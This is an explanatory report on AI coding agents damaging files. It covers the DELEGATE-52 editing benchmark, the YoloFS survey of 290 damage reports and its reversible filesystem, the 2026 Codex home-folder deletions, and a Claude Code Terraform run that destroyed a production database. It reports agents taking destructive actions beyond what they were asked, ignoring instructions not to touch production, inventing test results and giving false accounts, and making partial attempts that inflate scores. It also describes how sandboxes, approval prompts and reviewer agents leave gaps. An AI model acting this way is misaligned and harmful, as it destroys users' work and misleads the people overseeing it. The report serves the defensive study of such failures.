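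When the rule does stop a change, a person should see the deleted names and decide, as with environment variables. If a message had said that the Makefile change removes `deploy`, `test` and 14 other targets, the change would have been much harder to approve without noticing the loss than it was as a diff among 61 others. HEMgreen asked Cursor for something like this. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, a user whose files an agent had emptied in 2025 made the simpler suggestion that the editor block any edit that empties a file, because an agent can still delete a file that should be removed.

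Limits on deleted lines don't catch altered lines, such as a changed port number. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), the study behind the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, found that stronger models damage documents mainly by changing text rather than dropping it.

An atomic write protects against a different kind of loss. The program writes the new version to a temporary file in the same folder, then renames it over the original in a single step. Anything that opens the file gets either the whole old version or the whole new one, even if the computer crashes halfway. This would have saved the Antigravity files despite the faulty order of operations, because opening a temporary file for writing doesn't empty the original. It wouldn't have saved the Makefile or the Unity scene, because in both cases the program wrote a complete file with the wrong content.

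Still, a good time to run the other checks is after writing the temporary file, while the original is intact. *PatchWrite* first builds a candidate version, then tests whether the document still compiles and whether its numbers and citations have a source. If either test fails, it leaves the original unchanged.

In a trial with qwen3.7-plus, *PatchWrite* accepted 75% of 192 edits. All 48 failures happened because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. Yang then told the model to comment out such lines instead, and acceptance rose to 100%, but the share of accepted edits that passed the test of whether the fault was repaired fell from 94% to 85%. A strict format should therefore include a proper way to delete lines. *PatchWrite* also rewrites a whole section when an edit fails, which brings back the risk that its 40-line limit was meant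 to remove.

If the harness runs these checks only in its own editing tools, they miss changes made through other commands. Antigravity's agent changed its files through a Python command, and Cursor's agent now edits large files through `sed`. To cover such commands, a harness has to copy the files before each command and count the deleted lines afterwards. The copy has to include uncommitted work, so comparing with the last commit isn't enough.

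## DELEGATE-52: measuring what models lose when they edit documents

The Makefile that Cursor's agent cut to 31 lines was short enough to read all at once, so the agent probably lost the old targets while rewriting text it could see. We can't tell from one user's report how often that happens. In April 2026, three researchers at Microsoft measured such losses by giving 19 language models a large set of editing tasks called DELEGATE-52. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, even the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 edits.

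Partial reads can't explain these losses. In the main experiment, the researchers put every document into the model's context window in full before each edit. Each edit also took place in a new session, so the model never worked from a summary or an old copy from earlier in the conversation. A read-before-write rule would have allowed all of these edits.

### Instructions that cancel each other out

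Testing edits usually takes a lot of work, because somebody has to prepare the correct result of each one. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using pairs of opposite instructions. The first is to transform a document, and the second is to undo the transformation. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the original serves as the correct result.

One pair uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. Some transformations, such as reordering the sections of a document, can't normally be undone because the original order is lost. In those cases the instructions require the model to record the original order in an extra file.

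DELEGATE-52 contains 310 "work environments", about six for each of 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and Docker files. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten pairs of instructions, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model doesn't need. In the main test, a model makes ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit starts from the previous one's output, with no corrections in between.

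The reconstruction score after *k* edits is

RS@*k* = sim(original document, document after *k*/2 round trips)

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the study reports as a percentage. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. It parses both versions into their parts and compares those, so differences in wording or layout that don't affect the meaning cost nothing. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g costs a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead costs nothing.

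### One round trip on a configuration file

Take a hypothetical file with ten settings:

```
[web]
port = 8080
timeout = 30
workers = 4

[database]
host = db1.internal
port = 5432
timeout = 30
pool = 20

[cache]
host = cache1.internal
port = 6379
ttl = 300
```

The forward instruction asks the model to put the hosts and ports in one file and everything else in another, and to label each setting with its section. The model gets the first file right but writes the second like this:

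```
web.timeout = 30
web.workers = 4
database.timeout = 300
database.pool = 20
```

The model has skipped `ttl`, the number of seconds the cache keeps an item, and given that value to the database timeout. The backward instruction asks for a single file again, grouped by section. The model merges the two files without further error and returns nine settings, eight of them correct. If every setting counts equally, the score is 8/10, or 80.

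The study also divides the loss into deletion and corruption by counting elements. The model returned nine of ten settings, so deletion accounts for 1 − 9/10, or 10 points. Corruption accounts for 9/10 − 8/10, also 10 points. The method is a little crude. If the model had invented a tenth setting, the count would have matched and the formula would have shown no deletion, even though `ttl` was missing.

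The next round trip starts from those nine settings. The model never receives the original again, so even a flawless edit can't restore `ttl`.

### Scores after 20 edits

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
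| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about half. Scores after only a few edits are a poor predictor of these final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead.

The losses slow down over successive round trips. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of the document in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished at about 56 (100 × 0.943^10) instead of 71.5. Part of the reason is that most environments have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a check of this effect on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 when it repeated one pair ten times and 66.9 when it rotated through different pairs. A configuration file that receives many kinds of request is therefore probably at more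 risk than one that gets the same routine change every week.

In a longer run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7, and the model was still losing content at the end.

### Longer documents lose a larger share

To test the effect of length, the researchers built documents of about 10,000 tokens in five fields, including accounting and spreadsheets, and made shorter versions by removing entries. GPT 5.4 followed the same instructions at every length. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 at 1,000 tokens, 79.0 at 4,000 and 59.9 at 10,000.

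Damage grew faster with document length than the earlier estimate for the firewall file would predict. That estimate assumed that a model miscopies each line with the same small probability, so a longer file is more likely to contain an error, but the expected share of bad lines stays the same. In the experiment, the share grew. If the score is treated as a share of the text, GPT 5.4 lost the equivalent of about 86 tokens from the shortest documents and about 4,000 from the longest, which is nearly 50 times as much damage for a tenfold increase in length.

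Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. With only five documents at each length, the scores are noisy (the 6,000-token documents scored highest after two edits), but the trend over 20 edits is clear. The 65,000-token firewall file in the worked example is far beyond the tested range, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the trend to it. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a model could safely retype the file repeatedly.

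Splitting a long configuration into smaller files should help, provided the agent rewrites only the file it needs to change. The deployment tool must then load every file, or it may treat the missing ones as deleted.

Irrelevant documents in the context also lowered scores. GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when the researchers removed them. An agent that reads a dozen neighbouring files before rewriting one may therefore make more errors in the rewrite.

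### A few large failures cause most of the loss

In most runs, a model returned the document almost intact for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These sudden losses aren't visible in the average scores, which fall smoothly.

The researchers counted every drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip as a critical failure. These failures caused about 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and as much as 97% for the weakest models. Better models had critical failures less often and later. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini's runs had at least one, compared with 50% for Claude and 55% for GPT 5.4.

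This pattern can easily mislead teams that try out an agent on a few files. Only 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a team that tested a single round trip would most likely see nothing seriously wrong. By the end of the tenth round trip, more than half of the runs had had at least one critical failure.

Large failures are at least fairly easy for software to catch. A check that compares the settings before and after an edit doesn't have to be very sensitive to detect that a tenth of them changed when the user asked for one new timeout.

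### Deleted text and altered text

A check on file size or deleted lines would catch less. In the count-based analysis, which covers 38 of the 52 fields, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, like the database timeout of 300 seconds.

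The difference between weak and strong models is less certain than those figures suggest. When the researchers also labelled failures by type, deletion accounted for 28% to 43% of failures in every model, with Claude 4.6 Opus lowest and GPT 4o among the highest. By both methods, the strong models alter more than they delete.

To catch altered values in a configuration file, a harness can parse the old and new versions, as the study's scoring programs do, and list every setting whose value has changed. This is much easier than it would be for a novel, because configuration formats are made for programs to parse. The user can then compare the list with the request and notice, for example, that two timeouts changed when only one should have.

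Asking another model whether the two versions match is a weaker substitute. The study compared GPT 5.4's ratings of document pairs, from 0 to 100, with those of the scoring programs. When the two versions were of similar length, the correlation was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The model tended to rate damaged documents highly when they looked much like the originals. A reviewer that sees a list of changed settings instead of two whole files may well do better, but the study didn't test that.

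### Results for code and configuration

Eleven of the 52 fields involve code and configuration. For these, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* gives ranges for the score after 20 edits:

| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 98 or more | 98 or more | 98 or more |
| Malware | 98 or more | 95–98 | 90–95 |
| Makefile | 90–95 | 90–95 | 90–95 |
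| Infrastructure | 90–95 | 80–90 | 80–90 |
| Filesystem | 95–98 | 90–95 | 70–80 |
| Database schema | 95–98 | 55–70 | 90–95 |
| Docker | 80–90 | 80–90 | 70–80 |
| DNS | 80–90 | 80–90 | 70–80 |
| Translation | 70–80 | 90–95 | 55–70 |
| JSON | 55–70 | 55–70 | 55–70 |
| Graphviz | below 55 | below 55 | below 55 |

Most of these results are better than the models' overall averages, but few would be acceptable for a live system. A wrong entry in a DNS file, which connects names such as `example.com` to the addresses of machines, can take a website offline. All three models did badly on JSON, the format of OpenClaw's settings and many others, although the study's JSON documents may not resemble those settings. Results were worst for Graphviz files, which describe diagrams in text.

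Each field has about six documents, so one or two critical failures can change a result a lot. That may be why Claude scored 55–70 on database schemas while GPT 5.4 scored 90–95. The ranges give only a rough idea of which formats cause trouble.

In DELEGATE-52, a model counts as ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and Python was the only field in which most models did. Even this standard is too low for many configuration files. An error rate of 2% across the 2,600 firewall rules would leave 52 of them wrong.

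The Python result also looks odd. GPT 5 Nano, which finished at 10.0 overall, scored 98 or more on Python, while the much stronger o3 scored only 90–95. The researchers link the good results to the training that models get on code, but that doesn't explain why one of the weakest models did so well on Python and scored below 55 in all ten other fields in the table. It's likely that the Python tasks were much easier than the rest or that the program that scored them was much more lenient. The result doesn't show that models can already maintain infrastructure scripts unsupervised.

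In another respect, the tasks were harder than ordinary configuration work. They required the model to reshape much of the document, whereas an engineer usually wants one rule or one timeout changed. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks involving splitting and merging, or sorting items into classes, scored somewhat worse than tasks that only manipulated pieces of text. The correlations were very weak (below 0.1 in size), so task type explains little of the difference between scores. Average scores also fell as tasks combined more of these operations, from 94.0 for one operation to 82.6 for five. That correlation was even weaker, and only about 5% of tasks needed four or more operations.

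### Why a basic set of tools did not help

In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out the changed documents directly. It would be natural to expect an agent to do better, since it can run a script that moves text without retyping it. The researchers tested this with four OpenAI models, and all four did worse:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tasks done only by writing files |
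|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 49% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 47% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 81% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 75% |

The tools explain much of this. The harness let a model read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished. The writing tool replaced the whole file, and there was no search-and-replace tool. A model that chose to write a file therefore had to reproduce the whole file, as it had without tools, but with a longer context. Using tools took two to five times as many input tokens, and models handle long contexts less well.

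The two models that were harmed least by having tools also used Python most. GPT 5.4 used only code for 45% of its tasks, and GPT 4.1 did so for 10%. Scripts may have protected some of the text, but a stronger model would probably do better with any set of tools.

Partial reads are also harder to rule out here than in the main experiment. The reading tool returned whole files, but the harness cut the output of Python scripts at 10,000 characters, which is shorter than many of these documents. A model that printed a file from a script could have seen only the beginning. The study doesn't report whether this happened, but truncation probably caused few of the losses, since models could read whole files with the reading tool.

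The test harness required a model to write something before finishing, but it never checked what the model had written. A better harness could offer targeted edits and compare each result with the original. Targeted edits alone wouldn't solve these tasks, because splitting a ledger into a dozen files affects nearly every line. For that kind of work, the agent should decide where each entry belongs and have a script copy the entries.

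Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' reply to discussion of their paper, makes a similar point. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warns against treating the simple harness as typical of commercial products, which can add checks and specialised tools. This is a fair objection to claims that agents in general lose a quarter of what they edit. But Microsoft sells such products, and the reply includes no measurements of how much they reduce the loss.

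### How far the scores can be trusted

A round trip shows only the combined result of two edits, so if a timeout comes back wrong, the score doesn't show which edit damaged it. People seldom ask for an edit and then its exact reverse, so 20 edits in this test may not be equivalent to 20 edits in an office. The test also excludes edits that can't be undone, such as removing outdated settings.

A model could cheat its way to a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, so outright cheating was rare. But about one edit in six was only a partial attempt. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

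On the other hand, the experiment has no checking between edits, which tends to make it overstate the losses teams would see in practice. Many teams keep their configuration in Git and review each change, and a reviewer who catches a critical failure stops it from reaching the next edit. An error that gets through review stays in the file and carries into later edits, just as in the experiment.

The scores are also out of date. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and the leading companies have all released stronger models since. Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for those models, but they would very probably beat the best score of 80.9. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5, compared with 14.7 for the version of GPT 4o tested, which was 16 months older, and it scored 11 points more than GPT 5.1, which was only four months older.

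Microsoft has published the tasks and the code, so anyone can run the test on a newer model. The researchers also suggest using the tasks to train models, but a model trained on them could score well without being any safer with a company's own files. A team should therefore also try round trips on copies of its own configuration.

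## YoloFS: 290 reports of file damage and a filesystem that holds changes for review

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University collected 290 public reports of agents damaging files on people's own machines. They then built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. YoloFS can reverse damage to local files whatever the cause, including a partial read, but the agent or the user has to notice the damage first.

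### Where the reports came from

Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, mostly Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

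The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They worked out the labels for causes and effects by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Writing to files made up 44% of the harmful operations, deletion 39% and leaking secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on unaware in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results.

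Where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses were permanent, either wholly (23%) or in part (17%). Another 29% took a lot of work to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

### What public reports can show about frequency

These are shares of published complaints, so they don't show how often agents damage files. Nobody knows how many sessions over the same two years ended without a problem. Claude Code may lead the list because it is unusually destructive, or because it has many users and a busy public issue page.

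People are also more likely to write about a dramatic loss than one they fixed in a minute, so permanent losses are probably less common in everyday use than in the reports. Losses that go unnoticed at first are probably more common than in the reports, because people can only report damage they notice. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known. A company may never trace a delayed outage, like the one in the firewall example, to the agent.

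The collection is better evidence of how agents damage files. Similar failures appear in several competing products, so one bug or careless company can't explain them.

### Configuration files and partial reads among the 290

Based on the one- or two-line descriptions in the study's appendix, 17 of the reports concern configuration or infrastructure files, not counting attacks in which hidden instructions made an agent rewrite settings. In 11 of the 17, an agent or its harness damaged or deleted a configuration file. In four, an agent altered one, mostly without permission. The remaining two concern infrastructure code. In one of these, Claude Code destroyed two days of uncommitted work by resetting a project to an earlier version.

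The 11 files were damaged in different ways. The coding agent Cline replaced a whole `.env` file, where many projects keep their environment variables, with a single variable, destroying the other credentials. Claude Code converted Cyrillic web addresses wrongly and wrote the results into live configuration files, leaving somebody else's real domain in one of them. Gemini CLI's own program, without any involvement from the model, caused a lost update by writing the settings it had loaded at startup over a user's recent edits.

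Only one of the 290 descriptions mentions a truncated read. In that case, Gemini CLI overwrote large files with the fragments it had read, then tried to recover them with a Git command that made the loss worse. Gemini CLI also rewrote a project log without its history, which another description attributes to compaction. In a related case, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied the empty stand-ins that iCloud can leave on a computer in place of documents. It then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

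None of the descriptions connects a partial read with a damaged configuration file, so none clearly matches the firewall example. The failure may be rare, and it is also hard to diagnose because users see the shortened file but seldom see what the read tool returned. In two reports, Codex replaced files of 20,000 and 30,000 lines with a short piece of new code. A partial read could explain both, since files that long far exceed the usual read limits, but the descriptions don't give the cause.

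### Approval fatigue

The harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, the model to 168 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105, with many reports involving more than one of these factors. Harnesses have guardrails, but each leaves gaps. Rules for the built-in editing tools don't cover shell commands. Filters on shell commands check the text of a command, which doesn't reliably show what it will do to files. A sandbox, which confines commands to certain folders, blocks some legitimate work outside those folders and permits any damage inside them.

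Many harnesses therefore ask the user to approve risky actions. After dozens of prompts, people stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. One user in the study repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without looking. Others turn the prompts off altogether, which users call "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the user could tell little about a command's effects from the text shown in the prompt.

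*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 Codex actions need to go beyond the sandbox. In the default mode, each of these would interrupt the user, though many are mundane network calls or short scripts. Frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which has neither prompts nor a sandbox.

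A contributor to the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* did this because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. The contributor later found about 240 GB of files missing.

OpenAI's alternative, auto-review, has a second agent judge the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In the same illustration, it approves 713 of the 720 actions and rejects 7, and only 3 of those rejections lead to a question to the user. This solves the fatigue problem, but the reviewing agent still has to predict what a command will do before it runs.

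### The Codex deletions of July 2026

Several users who ran Codex without these protections lost files in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports about its model GPT-5.6 and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode with both the sandbox and auto-review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). To set up a temporary folder, the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the environment variable that contains the location of the user's home folder. It then mistakenly deleted the home folder and the user's files in it.

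Presumably `$HOME` still had its original value when the agent cleaned up. The agent was wrong about which folder `$HOME` referred to, so a read-before-write rule would not have helped.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a second agent, reviewing the work during a clean-up, got the value of `$HOME` wrong and deleted most of the files in AI investor Matt Shumer's home folder on a Mac. Shumer stopped it, but too late to save them. People can rarely react fast enough to prevent such losses. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second.

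Users also reported damage that the `$HOME` mistake doesn't explain. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions developers who lost entire production databases. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one developer describes damage that began after the agent finished the requested task. OpenAI had documented related behaviour in its tests before releasing the model.

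OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but unacceptable even in full-access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company promised to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer modes and add checks to the harness. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by August, Codex verified the target of a deletion command before running it.

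That check suits this error because software can easily recognise a home folder. It would also catch the mistake Willison (2025) records, in which Claude Code added `~/`, the shorthand for the home folder, to the end of a command meant to delete three project folders. But it wouldn't protect a configuration file that an agent overwrites.

### One `.env` file on YoloFS

YoloFS lets most of an agent's commands run without asking for permission, because it can reverse their changes to files. It sits between those commands and the computer's ordinary filesystem, so every file operation they make passes through it.

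Suppose the shop from the Lambda example keeps its nine variables in a local `.env` file as well. An engineer asks an agent to turn on detailed logging, and the agent runs this command:

```
echo "LOG_LEVEL=DEBUG" > .env
```

`>` replaces everything in the file, whereas `>>` would have added a line at the end. On an ordinary filesystem, the other eight variables would be gone, much as in the Cline report.

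On YoloFS, the command writes to a new file in a separate store. YoloFS keeps a map of where the current version of each changed file is, so the agent finds the one-line version when it opens `.env`. The original stays on the disk with all nine variables, and a program running outside YoloFS still reads it. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in the map and leaves the original in place. This design would have made the Codex deletions reversible, but YoloFS runs only on Linux and Shumer used a Mac.

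When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. Here the list contains only a change to `.env`. If the agent realises its mistake, it can go back to the previous snapshot. YoloFS then rebuilds the earlier map from a journal of all the changes, so `.env` again points to the original file and the agent can try a targeted edit. The journal also keeps the abandoned attempt, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

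However, the agent may well notice nothing wrong, because it meant to change `.env` and the list shows that `.env` changed. The number of removed lines would be a much better warning.

The user can then catch the error by reviewing the session's combined changes. A comparison of the two versions shows nine deleted lines and one new one. The user, not the agent, decides whether to accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later. If the user discards them, the original file stays unchanged. If the user accepts them without review, YoloFS replaces the original and the eight variables are lost. A long session that changes 62 files, like the commit with the shortened Makefile, would be as hard to review in YoloFS as anywhere else.

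YoloFS also leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools. If a colleague adds a tenth variable to the real `.env` while the agent's version is waiting for review, accepting that version would presumably erase the colleague's change.

Discarding changes can't help once an agent has read a secret and sent it somewhere, so YoloFS controls access separately. By default, it asks the user before a command reads files in the home folder. The user can answer once or set a lasting rule for a file or folder, which applies whichever command the agent uses. One such rule allows reading but asks before any write, and on `.env` it would have paused the `echo` command before the file changed. This seems a good setting for the few files where a bad edit could take down a service.

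### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

To test whether agents use the snapshots, the researchers wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a command that checked code style deleted source files, and one that ran tests deleted the sample data the tests needed. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source the agent couldn't see. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on YoloFS and didn't tell it to look for damage.

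Claude noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. After the style check, it saw that two files had disappeared, found this "unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the earlier snapshot. In the other three tasks it accepted the damage:

| Task | Hidden side effect | Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | deleted the source folder after copying it | normal for a deployment |
| Install | replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults | safe and expected |
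| Fix configuration | reset `config.json` and `settings.yaml` | expected corrections |

YoloFS still held these changes for the user, who could have discarded them. But both tasks that damaged configuration files are in this table. An installer or a repair tool is supposed to change settings, so changed settings look less suspicious than source code deleted after a style check. In both tasks, Claude read the new contents and found them plausible. An agent that doesn't know which of the old values mattered has little basis for a better decision.

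None of the agents did well without YoloFS. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. Gemini CLI caused it in 9 and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex asked for approval in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command, not the hidden effect, so the researchers didn't count them as successes.

Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Two missing files stand out in a project that small, but they would be easier to overlook after a command that changes hundreds of files.

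### Routine tasks

Users are likely to switch off a safety system that gets in their way, as they did when sandboxes drove them to Full Access. The researchers therefore also gave the agents 112 simple tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting one file, some of which involved files outside the project folder. They told all the agents to use shell commands so that differences between built-in tools wouldn't affect the results.

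| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | User prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's prompts from roughly 100 to 45 over the whole set without lowering its success rate. YoloFS produced no prompts inside the project folder. Codex did equally well on both measures, so the reason to choose YoloFS over Codex's sandbox is the ability to undo damage.

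Each of these tasks has a single step, and the test program chose "don't ask again" wherever it could. A person who answers more cautiously would see more prompts. YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing files took about as long as on an ordinary Linux filesystem, and accepting more than 100,000 files at the end of a programming session took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Git and built-in undo

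Many developers already rely on Git to recover from bad edits, and it is often enough. In *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, a Cursor user reports that files the agent had only read ended up empty, including a 22,604-byte billing program. Git could restore them because they were already in the project's history.

Git wouldn't have helped recover the shop's `.env`. Teams usually tell Git to ignore that file to keep passwords out of a history that many people can read, but that leaves some of the most important settings with no earlier version to restore. Git also can't restore uncommitted work, and it doesn't cover files outside the project.

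Git stores its history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which an agent can delete. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code deleted this folder, destroying at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Regularly pushing commits to another machine protects against this.

Seven of the 290 reports describe an agent product's undo feature that failed or caused damage itself. A user of Windsurf, another code editor, recovered only about a tenth of the deleted code. Cursor crashed after deleting a project's files and lost the checkpoints needed to restore them. Undo in Antigravity also failed to restore the source files that _Z11 lost to a Python command. An undo feature that covers only the product's own editing tools, such as Claude Code's `/rewind`, can't reverse changes an agent makes through the shell.

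Some older filesystems, such as ZFS, can also keep snapshots, and one user in the study recovered a deleted Git history that way. But restoring a snapshot of the whole disk may discard the user's own recent work along with the agent's. YoloFS's main advantage for this purpose is that it separates the user's changes from the agent's. On a Mac or Windows machine, the practical substitute is frequent backups that the agent can't reach, which also cover `.env`.

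### Changes that have left the machine

A local filesystem can't undo a change that an agent has already sent to a cloud provider. If the agent overwrites `.env` and then runs a deployment command, the command sends the agent's one-line version to the live service. Discarding the session restores the file on the engineer's machine, but the live service still has no database address.

dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* reports a much larger loss of this kind. A developer used Codex to write a script that would compare a database with the company's cloud storage and remove files that were no longer needed. The script left 34 KB of 3 TB. The data survived in the end, but YoloFS could have restored only the files on the developer's computer.

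The filesystem also can't undo effects on running programs. In the unconfirmed report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames Codex with the newer GPT-6 Sol for damage costing more than $10,000. A filesystem might have preserved the server's files, but it couldn't have undone the interruption to the programs that depended on them.

YoloFS can indirectly interrupt a deployment. Cloud tools often keep their login details in the home folder, so YoloFS would prompt the user before a deployment command could read them. The prompt only covers access to the file, though, and doesn't show what the command will delete. Once the user has allowed access permanently, later deployments run without a prompt. Limits on the deletion itself have to come from the cloud provider or the deployment tool.

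Discarding local changes after a deployment can make matters worse. Some deployment tools keep a local file that records what they have created in the cloud. If YoloFS restores an older version of that file, the tool's next run uses an outdated record of what exists.

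## DataTalks.Club: a Terraform run without the record of what existed

Terraform, a deployment tool, keeps a local file recording what it has created in the cloud. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to put a small website online from a new laptop, but that file was still on his old one. Within about an hour, the agent had deleted the servers, network and database behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community he founded for people learning data engineering and machine learning. The database contained two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev described the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the newsletter name alexeyondata, and later in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

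Claude didn't cut a configuration file short. What mattered was which copy of Terraform's record was in the working folder when each command ran.

### Configuration, state and plan

Infrastructure managed with Terraform exists in three forms, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. The configuration is a set of text files in which engineers describe the networks, servers and databases they want. The state file is Terraform's record of the resources it manages, including each one's cloud identifier. The third form is the cloud itself, which has no central list of resources, so a program has to query each one separately.

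Terraform needs the state file because the configuration doesn't identify particular machines. A block called `aws_db_instance.main` describes a database, but only the state file connects that block to a specific database in the account.

`terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state and lists the changes that would make the cloud match the configuration. `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state. Both `apply` and `destroy` normally print the plan and wait for someone to type "yes", but the option `-auto-approve` skips the wait.

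| In the configuration | In the state | What `terraform apply` does |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | updates the resource if it differs, otherwise leaves it alone |
| yes | no | creates it |
| no | yes | deletes it |
| no | no | nothing, even if the resource exists in the cloud |

### From a missing state file to a deleted database

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude advised giving it its own Terraform project. Grigorev instead added it to the Terraform project that ran the course platform so the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

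The agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` with its permission checks turned off. Grigorev told Rootly that the new site needed five or six resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. The state file was missing, so Terraform was about to build the entire course platform again. Grigorev had assumed the file was in S3, Amazon's file storage, but it was on the old laptop. Grigorev stopped the command after it had created some of the duplicates.

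Grigorev then told Claude to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new resources, and to delete only those. In the interview, Grigorev also remembers telling Claude not to touch production and to show the list first. While Claude was deleting the resources, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across as an archive and pointed Claude to it for comparison, thinking the clean-up was finished. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

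Claude couldn't delete some of the remaining duplicates one by one, so it said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. The course platform went offline, and when Grigorev asked where the database was, Claude said it had been deleted.

The same command would have done very different things at different points that evening:

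| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First plan on the new laptop | nothing | nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped `apply` | the duplicates | the duplicates |
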